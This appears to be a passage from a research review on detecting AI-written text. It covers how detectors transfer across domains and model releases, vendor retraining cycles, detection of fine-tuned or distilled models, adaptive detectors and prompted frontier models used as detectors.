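More training data didn't reliably help. On FAID, detectors trained on the other three benchmarks combined reached an AUROC of at most 0.828, compared with 0.920 for the detector trained on MIRAGE's 1,000 texts alone. But not every new benchmark is difficult. The MAGE detector detected an average of 89.6% of ChatGPT's answers in HC3, an early question-and-answer collection, with recall between 82% and 97% in the collection's five domains.

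### Confident errors about human text

To separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the language model, Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this for each domain, keeping the set of language models that generated the text the same. Average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 58.8%, compared with 80.1% when the training data covered all ten domains. Recall on the held-out domain ranged from 27.4% for BBC news to 86.6% for opinion posts from an online debating forum.

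The ten tests used 5,000 human and 5,000 AI texts. RoBERTa gave 99.4% of them a probability of being AI that was either at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of those confident predictions were right. It gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts a probability of at least 0.95.

Almost all of RoBERTa's confident errors were on human texts. Of its roughly 3,080 wrong confident verdicts, 3,019 labelled human texts as AI. The other 60 or so labelled AI texts as human, an error it made on about one in eighty AI texts. (The 69% is rounded, so the true count could be anywhere from about 10 to 110.) In an unfamiliar domain, this detector mistook most human texts for AI text but hardly ever confidently mistook AI text for human text.

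The average AUROC in these tests was still 0.934, but AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks AI texts above human ones. If every human text in a new domain scores 0.97 and every AI text scores 0.999, the AUROC is 1, yet a threshold below 0.97 carried over from the old domains would flag every human text as AI.

Borile and Abrate (2025), cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, attribute poor transfer to spurious correlations. For example, if the human texts in a detector's training data happen to be casual, the detector may learn to treat formal vocabulary as a sign of AI and then misclassify formal human writing in another domain. Shen and colleagues partly corrected the problem with ten labelled examples of each class from the new domain (see the next section for this kind of remedy).

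### New models compared with new domains

FAID allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of unfamiliarity. Its detectors sort texts into three classes: human, AI, and written by both. The training data consists of student theses and paper abstracts. One test replaces the models with Qwen, Mistral and Gemma but keeps the academic writing. Another keeps the familiar models but replaces the academic writing with essays for IELTS, an English-language exam. A third does both. Shen and colleagues give these accuracies:

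| Detector | Nothing new | New models | New domain | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.7% | 92.7% | 72.7% | 67.7% |
| FAID's own detector | 95.6% | 93.3% | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 94.3% | 75.7% | 52.8% | 62.9% |

RoBERTa's score fell by 21 percentage points on the new domain but by only one point on the new models, which is less than the typical variation between training runs on that test. LLM-DetectAIve, an earlier detector, lost almost 19 points on the new models, so detectors don't always transfer well between models. Two of the three detectors also scored higher when both the models and the domain were new than when only the domain was. The test sets must therefore differ in difficulty for other reasons, and gaps of a few points mean little.

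Models may well write alike while domains differ, but the table can't show this, because the new-domain test also brings in new human writing. Suppose a detector misclassifies 5% of human texts and 5% of AI texts, in a test with equal numbers of both. If a new model doubles the share of AI texts it misses to 10%, accuracy drops from 95% to 92.5%. If a new domain has the same effect on AI texts but also raises the share of human texts it misclassifies to 45%, accuracy drops to 72.5%, even though the AI text is no harder to recognise than the new model's.

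These numbers are invented, but the errors in the MAGE experiment were overwhelmingly of this kind. So FAID's gap may reflect how varied human writing is as much as how similar models are. The three-class accuracy can't separate these two explanations, because it also counts confusing an AI text with a jointly written one as an error. Some extra training on IELTS essays raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the new domain to 91.5%, so the essays were not inherently hard to classify.

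El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, found that detection worsened about as much on unseen model families as on unseen domains. They added newer models to the MAGE dataset, bringing the total to 30, and described each text by 284 linguistic features. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes, fell by an average of 0.117 when they left the tested model family out of training, and by 0.103 when they left out the tested domain.

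Most of the family effect comes from two old families, though. The score fell by 0.354 for EleutherAI's models and by 0.199 for Meta's OPT. Without those two, the average drop is only about 0.05. For OpenAI's models the score rose, from 0.555 for a classifier trained on OpenAI's texts to 0.610 for one trained on the other six families. (The classifiers for unfamiliar families also had more varied training data, so the drops understate the cost of not having seen a family.)

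FAID's Qwen, Mistral and Gemma may be closer to the models in its training data than OPT is to the rest of MAGE. Gemma, for example, comes from Google, which also makes Gemini. The theory in the previous section predicts this pattern, because a detector's miss rate can't change much if the features it uses hardly change.

Newer tests on single model families give results closer to FAID's. The detector in *MELD* (2026) was trained without DeepSeek text, yet it caught 98.0% of texts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 98.3% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at a false positive rate of 1%. *SenFlow* (2026) tested documents that mix human and AI sentences, and reports an F1 of 0.868 with unfamiliar models and 0.811 with unfamiliar domains. As in FAID, the score was lower with unfamiliar domains, but the gap was much smaller.

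### Which habits carry over

If models share a style, the features that describe that style should work on model families the detector has never seen. El Attar and colleagues tested this by removing one group of features at a time and retraining the detector. Removing the three measures of lexical richness, which describe how varied a text's vocabulary is, lowered the score for every unfamiliar family by 3 to 18 percentage points. Removing any other group did not lower scores consistently.

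The classifier was also tested on four new domains, with AI texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its macro F1 was 81.1% with all 284 features and 89.4% with only the three vocabulary features, so adding the other 281 lowered the score. This agrees with the stylometric footprint study, where lexical diversity was the best clue for most models. It is also probably the best direct evidence that a trait that models share helps a detector with unfamiliar sources. However, every AI text in the study continued the first 30 words of a human text, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

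Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, asked which features predict when transfer fails. They collected 12,000 human-written paper abstracts, news texts, product reviews and answers to questions. They then generated an AI counterpart to each text with every combination of seven models and six kinds of prompt, producing 504,000 AI texts. They fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as detectors, and trained each detector on data from one model, one domain and one kind of prompt.

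Most of these detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data. Accuracy fell most when the text came from a different domain, to as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news. It fell less when the text came from a different model, except that detectors trained on text by Qwen or Solar (a model by the Korean company Upstage) did poorly on text by Llama.

For each of 80 features, they calculated how far the difference between human and AI text had moved between training and test:

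$$\Delta_f = \big(f^{\text{train}}_{\text{human}} - f^{\text{train}}_{\text{AI}}\big) - \big(f^{\text{test}}_{\text{human}} - f^{\text{test}}_{\text{AI}}\big).$$

Suppose past-tense verbs make up 6% of the words in human news, 4% in Qwen's and 7% in Llama's. The human-minus-AI gap is 2 points for Qwen and −1 for Llama, so the shift is 3 points. If a detector learned from Qwen's text that few past-tense verbs indicate AI, this clue would mislead it on Llama's text, which has more of them than human news.

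The best predictor of transfer between models was past-tense verbs for the DeBERTa detectors (correlation 0.416) and the pronoun "it" for the RoBERTa detectors (0.385). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. After the strictest correction for testing 80 features, 15 remained significant for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa, but none remained significant for transfer between domains.

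The method can also miss features that affect transfer. Its formula keeps the sign of the shift, so if training on Llama and testing on Qwen gives −3, the reverse gives 3. If a difference in verb tense lowered accuracy equally in both directions, the two would cancel and the correlation would be zero. The study therefore explains why transfer works better in one direction than the other. A habit that all seven models share would barely affect the correlation, because it wouldn't shift between models. That may be why Xia and colleagues found no universal signal and El Attar and colleagues found one.

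### Successive releases from the same lab

New versions of a familiar model are the most common kind of unseen model. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested four OpenAI and four Anthropic models released between March 2023 and May 2025. The texts were short academic, news and creative pieces, but those for the Anthropic models included no news.

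Binoculars, the zero-shot detector that compares a text's surprisingness with a baseline, did well on some of the older models and much worse on most of the newer ones. These are its recall figures at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Model | Academic | News | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 11% | 30% |
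| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | – | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | – | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | – | 62% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | – | 81% |

The AUROC hid this failure. On GPT-4o's academic texts it was 0.88, while recall was zero.

David suggests that newer models write text whose statistics are closer to those of human writing. That can be only part of the explanation, because a RoBERTa detector trained on each model's text caught 95% to 100% of it at the same false positive rate. The texts were still easy to tell from human ones, but not by the quantity Binoculars measures.

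Detection also depends on the scoring model. Binoculars normally uses two Falcon models from 2023, but *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) tested it with others. On RAID, at a 5% false positive rate, its recall was 67.5% with Falcon, 70.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, and 37.1% with the newer Qwen3-8B, so a more recent scoring model doesn't necessarily improve detection. Binoculars did catch most of the fully AI-written texts in Perrone and Romano's tests, so it doesn't always fail.

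David also trained a RoBERTa detector on each model separately and tested it on the lab's other models. For OpenAI, average recall over ten training runs was:

| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

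A detector trained only on GPT-3.5 missed almost four in five texts by o4-mini, though both models come from OpenAI, so models from the same company don't necessarily write alike. A detector trained on o4-mini recognised GPT-4.1's texts much better than one trained on GPT-4.1 recognised o4-mini's. Those two models came out in the same month, so age can't be the only factor.

David concludes that training on newer models generally transfers better to older ones than the other way round. This holds for OpenAI's models, where average recall was 77% when detectors trained on newer models were tested on older ones, and 63% in the other direction. For Anthropic's models the averages were 68% and 72%, which slightly favours training on older models. The detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, while the one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's.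 Among the three later Claude models, recall was at least 79%.

Each of these detectors was trained on a single model, a much harsher condition than FAID's four families. A company that trains on every available release should do better, and David also tried combining training data from several models. A larger detector trained on all four OpenAI models caught an average of 72.9% of GPT-4o's texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding the Anthropic models to the training data lowered this to 38.0%. David interprets the drop as a sign that more varied training data gives the detector conflicting signals, which would support the argument that each new family makes detection harder.

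The evidence for that is weak, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Each average comes from three training runs, which gave 7.7%, 16.4% and 90.0% for the detector trained on both families. When David instead fixed recall at 90% and measured false positives, adding the other lab's models raised the false positive rate for GPT-4o but lowered it for GPT-3.5, from 1.16% to 0.59%.

### The missing test with a teacher and its student

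None of these experiments tests distillation directly. A brief literature search found no study that trains a detector on a teacher model's text and tests it on text from that teacher's student. David didn't test whether detectors trained on text from OpenAI's models recognise text from Anthropic's, or the reverse. Xia and colleagues included three Qwen models and four others, but didn't compare transfer within model families with transfer across them. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found that detectors didn't always perform best when trained on text from the model that wrote the test texts, and that the best model to train on depended on the detector.

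*LLMTrace* (2025) left all DeepSeek models out of a detector's training data, then tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its reasoning model R1. The F1 for AI text fell by less than 1.5 points, as it did for a Llama model and a Mistral model. Because R1 was also left out, the experiment doesn't show whether a detector trained on a teacher model's text can recognise its student's. The detector could have relied on patterns that remained from Qwen, if its training data included Qwen text, or on patterns common to most models.

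Xia and colleagues' seven models include another model distilled from R1, with Llama as its starting point. Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar had trouble with ordinary Llama, but the researchers describe transfer among the other models as more stable. Perhaps training on R1's answers replaced some of the patterns that made Llama's text hard to detect, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't include R1's own text.

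Rawat and colleagues studied the related problem of deciding whether a model had a given teacher. Their method was 82.9% accurate when tested on a student that had been left out when setting the threshold, and 60.5% accurate when a teacher was left out instead. The strength of the signal depended far more on the teacher than on the student. This gives some support to the idea that students of one teacher resemble one another, but the method uses token probabilities, which a text detector doesn't have.

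Researchers could easily test whether style passes from teacher to student in a form that detectors use. They could fine-tune two copies of the same base model, each on answers from a different teacher, and train one detector on each teacher's text. If style does pass on in this way, each detector should catch its own teacher's student more often than the other student. Both detectors would need the same human texts, and thresholds that give the same false positive rate.

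A version with released models needs no fine-tuning of language models. Kimi K3 resembles Claude and Qwen3.8 Max resembles GPT, so researchers could train one detector without Claude text and another without GPT text. Leaving out Claude should hurt recall more on K3, and leaving out GPT should hurt it more on Qwen3.8 Max. If neither omission mattered, the detectors would probably be relying on patterns that nearly all models share.

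To explain the gap in FAID, researchers would also have to report errors on human and AI texts separately. If the detector recognises familiar models' essays as reliably as their abstracts, and nearly all the new errors are on human essays, then accuracy drops in the new domain because the detector misclassifies human writing, and the comparison provides little evidence about how similar the models are.

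## How do detectors keep up with new releases?

Companies that sell AI detectors keep up with new models mainly by retraining. When a lab releases a model, these companies can generate text with it, add that text to the training data and release a new version of the detector. Until then, the detector works on the new model only if the model's text resembles that of older models. In spring 2026 the resemblance wasn't close enough, and for weeks Pangram's detector classified some text by new OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

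### The retraining cycle

Pangram's version of the cycle, described in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), started with about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, before ChatGPT. Pairing every document with an AI text would have cost far too much, and most of the pairs would have been wasted. A partly trained detector could already tell most human and AI texts apart, and a network learns little from examples it gets right. If the detector gives a human text a 0.1% probability of being AI, the slope that drives training is 0.001. At 90%, the slope is 0.9, so that mistake pushes the score 900 times as hard.

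The company therefore looks for mistakes and builds its training data around them:

1. Train a first detector on a limited set of human and AI texts.
2. Run it on the large pool of human documents and collect the ones it wrongly labels AI.
3. Have language models write a close counterpart to each of those documents, which Pangram calls a synthetic mirror. For an essay, a model can suggest a title and then write a new essay with that title.
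4. Add the documents and their mirrors to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2.

The mirrors keep the detector from judging authorship by topic. Suppose it mislabels some stiffly written human hotel reviews as AI. If the company added only those reviews to the training data, the detector could learn to label hotel reviews as human. When each human review is paired with an AI one, the detector has to find a difference in the writing.

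When a new model is released, the company can repeat step 3 with that model as the writer. But the search in step 2 covers only human documents, so it can't show whether the detector misses the new model's text. To find out, somebody has to generate text with the new model and check the detector's scores.

Emi and Spero also tested the detector on about 1,300 texts from each of seven open models that it had not trained on. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 99.6% and 100% of each model's texts, by the company's own figures. When they left email out of the training data, the detector missed about 2% of AI emails, several times its miss rate on any of the seven models.

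One of those models, Vicuna, is a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna is therefore a student of ChatGPT, whose text was presumably in the detector's training data. Recall on Vicuna was 99.85%, but it was about as high on the other six models, so the result doesn't show that training on ChatGPT's text helped the detector catch Vicuna's. Emi and Spero expected their detector to be the only one that would keep working as language models became more capable.

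### Ten weeks with GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had it rewrite abstracts of scientific papers and ran the results through the detector Pangram. Pangram labelled only 34% of them AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on text from older models. Its performance improved greatly with version 3.3.2, released in May, about ten weeks after GPT-5.4.

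Pangram (2026) acknowledged the problem when it announced version 3.3 on 13 May. It reported that detection had improved threefold on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold on Claude Opus 4.7, but didn't say whether it was counting texts caught or texts missed. The update was meant to reduce misses, so the figures probably mean that misses fell to a third for GPT-5.5 Pro and to less than a quarter for Opus 4.7. If they refer to texts caught, the previous version had caught less than a quarter of Opus 4.7's texts.

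Ren and colleagues note that Pangram had reported 99.5% recall on GPT-5.4 at about the time they measured 34%. They can't explain the gap, but suggest that their texts may have been a different length, or that their prompt and data may have been unfamiliar to the detector. Both figures could be right, since a detector might catch nearly all the essays a new model writes from scratch and still miss most of the abstracts the model rewrites.

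Average miss rates can hide this kind of failure. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for the May version, reports miss rates of 0.00% for academic writing, 0.23% for creative writing and 1.50% for a random sample of chatbot answers. These are the company's own figures, grouped by kind of writing rather than by source model. If a detector missed two-thirds of one new model's texts, and that model had written 1% of the test set, the average miss rate would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points.

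### Pangram 4 and GPTZero

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), also by the company and released on 29 July, gives the next version a miss rate of 0.34%, a false positive rate of 0.0041% and an AUROC of 0.9916. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the miss rate was measured on 519,993 texts by 26 models, and the previous version's miss rate was 1.99%.

The AUROC and the two error rates can't come from the same scores on the same texts. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI texts at a false positive rate near zero catches at least that share at every higher false positive rate, so the area under its curve must be at least 0.9965. The lower AUROC probably comes from a harder test set. Glickenhaus and colleagues also say that Pangram 4 performs better on unfamiliar text than Pangram 3 did, but an average over 26 models doesn't measure how well it would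 detect text from a model released next month.

Version 4.1 followed within a few months. Its model card lists AI translations and reference sections as outside the detector's scope and warns about errors in text extracted from PDFs, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes.

GPTZero, a competitor, says by contrast that its detector often recognises new language models easily without an update. It gives other reasons for its releases, such as new kinds of text and new tools for disguising AI writing. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the detector in *GPTZero*. It sorts texts into human, AI and several combinations of the two, and they attack it with paraphrasing tools and other methods to make it more robust.

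GPTZero reported that its December 2025 version caught 99.3% of the AI texts in a dataset from the Chicago Booth business school, while Pangram's detector caught 98.9%. Each wrongly flagged one of 1,992 human texts. The difference is 33 AI texts, and the dataset is too old to include any model from 2026. Two years earlier, Emi and Spero of Pangram found that GPTZero did very badly on GPT-4 text, and they thought its training data might not yet have included that model. Neither company is a neutral judge of the other, but Emi and Spero's explanation fits what later happened to Pangram with GPT-5.4.

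GPTZero also complains that researchers treat detectors as if they never change. Pangram released three builds of version 3.3 within six days in May, so a published error rate may apply to a version that customers no longer use.

### What the delay costs

Suppose a detector misses 3% of the text by every model it was trained on. A new model then comes out and soon writes 10% of all AI text, and the detector misses 30% of it. The overall miss rate becomes

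$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 5.7\%.$$

Out of 10,000 AI texts, the detector now misses 570 instead of 300, and more than half of the missed texts come from the new model. The detector's false positive rate stays the same. When an update lowers its miss rate on the new model's texts to 3%, its overall miss rate returns to 3%.

If the update takes ten weeks and nothing else changes, the average miss rate over the year is about 3.5%. But if another equally unfamiliar model captures 10% of the market every ten weeks, there is always one model the detector hasn't been updated for, and the miss rate stays at 5.7%.

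A new model that learned from a familiar teacher should do less damage. By the transfer bound from the theory section, a detector that misses 3% of the teacher's texts misses at most 8% of the student's if the total variation distance between the features it reads is 0.05. This table shows how the overall miss rate changes, using invented distances and a market share of 10% for each new model:

| What comes out | Miss rate on the new text | Overall miss rate |
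|---|---|---|
| A perfect copy of a familiar teacher | 3% | 3.0% |
| A student at a distance of 0.05 from a familiar teacher | at most 8% | at most 3.5% |
| A model with an unfamiliar style | 30% | 5.7% |
| A model missed as often as GPT-5.4's abstracts | 66% | 9.3% |
| An unfamiliar teacher and its perfect copy | 30% for each | 8.4% |

Distillation can also make things worse, as the last row shows. If the detector can't recognise text from a popular new teacher, it won't recognise text from close copies of that teacher either, so one gap in its training data affects several models. Retraining on the teacher's text should fix most of the misses on the copies as well.

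Nobody knows what distance to use for real models. If it is 0.27 or more, the bound allows a miss rate of 30%, and having a familiar teacher guarantees nothing beyond the original example. Measuring the benefit would require a test like the one proposed at the end of the previous section.

### Separating AI traits from one model's quirks

Detectors lag behind new releases partly because a trained detector uses any difference between its human and AI training texts, including quirks of particular models. If many of those AI texts come from a model that often uses the word "certainly", the detector may rely on that word and then miss texts from a model that never uses it. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, try to separate such quirks from traits that AI texts share.

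Their detector starts with BERT, a small language model from 2018, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Two small networks then compress that list into two codes. One code $a$ is for deciding whether the text is AI, and the other code $g$ is for deciding which model wrote it. For each code $z$ and its label $y$, training tries to minimise

$$-I(z;y) + \beta\, I(x;z),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $x$ is the text, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. The first term rewards a code for containing what its own task needs. The second penalises it for containing anything else about the text.

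The codes still overlap somewhat, so the researchers blend a text's AI code with statistics from another text's model code and train the detector to give the right verdict anyway. A verdict that depended on one model's quirks would often change after this blending.

The final stage of training freezes the two classifiers that read the codes and adjusts only the networks that produce them. The AI code has to help one classifier distinguish AI text from human text without helping the other identify the model, and the model code has to do the reverse. Training therefore penalizes any information in the AI code that helps identify the model.

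Pu and colleagues tested the method on 20 models from the MAGE benchmark, leaving out one of seven groups of models at a time. These are the accuracies on the group left out, compared with a plain BERT detector:

| Detector | FLAN-T5 | GPT | LLaMA | OPT | GLM | BigScience | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 60.9% | 78.6% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 92.4% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pu and colleagues | 68.9% | 82.7% | 88.0% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

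The new method does better on every group, by an average of 3.8 points. The paper's headline accuracy gain of up to 24.2% is over the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT on GLM, where the gain over plain BERT is 1.7 points. All of these models are old, and the newest in the GPT group is GPT-3.5.

EleutherAI's models were the easiest unseen group for Pu and colleagues' detector, but leaving them out of training hurt El Attar and colleagues' feature-based classifier more than leaving out any other family. How unfamiliar a model is therefore depends on what the detector measures in the text. Pu and colleagues' detector also kept improving as they trained it on more groups of models. This is evidence against David's suggestion that training on more varied models gives a detector conflicting signals, at least when the training method keeps the models' quirks separate.

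### Catching privately tuned models

A company that makes a detector can't generate training text with a model it doesn't know about. Anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it on their own documents and use it privately. By 2024, the website Hugging Face hosted more than 60,000 models derived from Llama. In *PhantomHunter*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on scientific abstracts and found that the accuracy of one existing detector fell by 41% after 11.3 million tokens of training.

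Fine-tuning leaves much of the original model intact, though. When the researchers compared the probabilities that different models gave to the same texts, a fine-tuned model usually resembled its own base model more than it resembled other families. PhantomHunter uses this resemblance in the following way:

1. It runs a text through three base models (Llama, Gemma and Mistral) and records the probability that each gives to every token.
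2. A small network turns the three lists of probabilities into features. During training, the researchers reward it for giving similar features to texts from the same family and different features to texts from different families.
3. A family classifier estimates which base model the text descends from.
4. Three specialised classifiers, one per family, each estimate the probability that the text is AI. The detector averages their answers, using the family estimates as weights.

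Suppose the family classifier gives Llama a probability of 0.6, Gemma 0.3 and Mistral 0.1, and the specialists for those families estimate the probability that the text is AI-generated at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The final estimate is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.79$. The detector can use family-specific information even when the family is uncertain.

Shi and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning each base model on several subjects and leaving the models tuned on one subject out of the detector's training. Macro F1 on these unseen models was between 96.2% and 97.1%, compared with 79.7% to 89.1% for a RoBERTa detector trained on the same data. In the hardest of the four settings, replacing the base models' probabilities with RoBERTa's features lowered the score from 96.2% to 81.1%, and removing the family specialists lowered it to 90.2%.

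At a false positive rate of 1%, PhantomHunter caught 99.5% of the AI texts. Four commercial detectors caught between 33% and 70%, though none had been trained on this kind of data. The comparison did not include Pangram or GPTZero. The family classifier was much weaker, with an average F1 as low as 61%.

PhantomHunter's use of families suits privately tuned models better than distilled ones. A privately tuned Llama inherits Llama's weights, while a model that another lab trained on Claude's answers inherits only some of Claude's traits. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so an outside company can't use Claude as a fourth base model. When Shi and colleagues added closed models to the training data as a group called "others", the detector caught 92.7% of GPT-4o mini's texts and 80.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. It did better on most of the open models' unseen descendants, even though its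 training data included text from both closed models.

The fine-tuning also differed from distillation because Shi and colleagues trained their models on human abstracts and answers, which should make the output more like human writing. When a developer trains a student model on Claude's answers, the student's output becomes more like another AI's.

### Adapting while the detector is in use

Ren and colleagues propose a detector that learns from the texts people submit to it. Their approach relies on many people using the same few models. They give the example of two professors who asked their students to disclose unauthorised AI use and got an unusual number of replies containing "sincerely apologize". Dozens of such replies together suggest a common source, although one alone would prove nothing.

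Shen and colleagues needed ten labelled examples of each class to help a detector with a new kind of writing. Ren and colleagues' main method needs no labels for the new text at all. It uses a collection of known human writing and a batch of submissions whose authors are unknown. Suppose a batch contains 700 essays by students and 300 by a new model:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the submissions. It gives each text a score for how human it looks.
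2. Pick a score so high that practically no AI text reaches it. If 50% of the known human texts score above it and 35% of the submissions do, then about 0.35 / 0.50 = 70% of the submissions are human.
3. Set aside the 70% of submissions that look most human, treat the other 300 as AI, and retrain. Repeat until the estimate settles.

This method can detect the new model's essays because there are many of them and they resemble one another more than they resemble the known human writing. A shared style therefore helps the method. If 300 students used 300 unrelated models, the leftover essays would have much less in common.

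The experiments used sentences from scientific abstracts and a small classifier called DistilBERT. In nearly every case, ordinary detectors caught at least 89% of the text by the model they were trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the text by GPT-OSS 120B. The adaptive version did nearly as well as a detector trained on the model that wrote the text, and sometimes better. Retraining took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

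Claude Code, a coding agent, also searched for rewriting prompts that would get AI text past each detector. Its prompts cut Pangram's recall from 96% to 27%, while the adaptive method still caught 93.3%. Before each new round, the ordinary DistilBERT detector was retrained on the agent's earlier texts, much as a detection company learns from each new model release. By the third round, it caught 49.2% of the new texts, while the adaptive detector caught 99%.

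The detectors behind those last two figures both wrongly flagged about 10% of the human sentences. I calculated this from their balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of human text labelled correctly), which Ren and colleagues report as 69.3% for the ordinary detector and 94.4% for the adaptive one. Because their false positive rates are similar, the two can be compared fairly, but the rate is too high for a teacher to use either one to accuse students. Pangram classified whole abstracts, and the same calculation gives it a false positive rate of about zero, so its 27% isn't directly comparable with the adaptive detector's 93.3%.

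The method also assumes that the human submissions resemble the known human texts. If 200 of the 700 students write in an unfamiliar genre, their essays may be among the leftovers that the detector treats as AI. Unfamiliar human writing causes many of the worst errors (see the previous section), and this procedure could reinforce them.

Ordinary retraining has a similar weakness, because a company can generate as much text as it likes with a new model but can't easily get new writing that is certainly human. This is why Pangram's original pool of human text stops in 2021. To test the effect of an ageing pool, Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2010. The ordinary detector correctly labelled 85.9% of human sentences from that year but 73.4% of those from 2020. An adaptive version that starts from known AI text instead of known human text stayed at about 90%, though it was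 worse at catching AI text.

### Asking a frontier model instead

Another way to keep up is to prompt a general language model to detect AI text and switch to a better model when one comes out. Desai and colleagues tested ten models this way on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon judged the prose correctly 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 98% for Pangram 4.1. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts.

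Those accuracies exclude human texts that a model had edited, because Pangram uses a different definition for edited texts. In a sample of 860 documents, the best prompted model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised 81.2% of the edited texts as AI prose, compared with 48.2% for ProseLens, a trained detector.

In the same sample, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Fable 5.2. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between detection accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. So labs have been improving these detectors without necessarily trying to. The correlation doesn't show why accuracy rises with capability, since more capable models are usually also newer and have probably seen more AI text and more discussion of it.

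GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, while Pangram 4.1 cost $376 at its standard price of five cents per 100 words. GPT-6.1 Sol is a cheap model, though. Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy in the sample, but the researchers didn't run it on the full collection because it was too expensive.

Bradley Emi, one of the paper's authors, works at Pangram and co-wrote its 2024 report and its Pangram 4 report. Jenna Russell, another author, also co-wrote the Pangram 4 report. The main finding hardly helps the company, since it means customers can get similar results for much less money. The connection matters more where the study uses Pangram's verdicts as the standard.

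The prompted models may have seen the public datasets during training, so Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after all the tested models had come out. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles, so the researchers measured how often the prompted models agreed with Pangram 4.1. Agreement was between 93% and 98%. The models labelled 0.5% to 5% of the articles AI when Pangram had labelled them human.

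This is good evidence that the models weren't just remembering the datasets. It is weaker evidence that they recognise text from new models, because Pangram and a prompted detector could both mistake a new model's articles for human writing and still agree. When they disagree, the prompted detector may be right. The researchers also tested 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

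*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) gives error rates for text whose source is known, with three generations of language models as both writers and prompted detectors:

| Detectors | Missed text by first generation | Missed text by second generation | Missed text by third generation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| Second generation | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
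| Third generation | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

A prompted detector can be used before a company has collected training data, yet text from new models can still be harder for it to recognise. The newest detectors were far better than the older ones on text by every generation, but they missed about twice as large a share of their own generation's text as of earlier generations' text. If the third and newest generation wrote half of all AI text and the first two wrote a quarter each, the newest detectors would miss about 10% of it, compared with under 7% if the newest models' text were as easy to recognise as the older models'.

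## Which AI text lacks the shared style?

The shared style is mostly the style of an assistant, so a detector that relies on it can fail when a model writes in another style, such as a particular novelist's. Aerts, writing for Pangram, argues that training assistants to give clear, helpful answers ingrains a preference for that kind of writing, which is then very hard to keep out of their text. She doesn't test this, but it fits the Olmo models, since most of their dense prose style appeared after the base stage. Models without assistant training are also generally harder to detect. GPT-OSS 120B is an exception, because it is an assistant but its vocabulary didn't give it away as other models' did.

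Two studies looked at models imitating individual writers. In one, researchers asked the models to imitate an author, and detectors still caught most of the text. In the other, researchers retrained a model on each author's books, and detectors caught almost none of the text.

### Imitation on request

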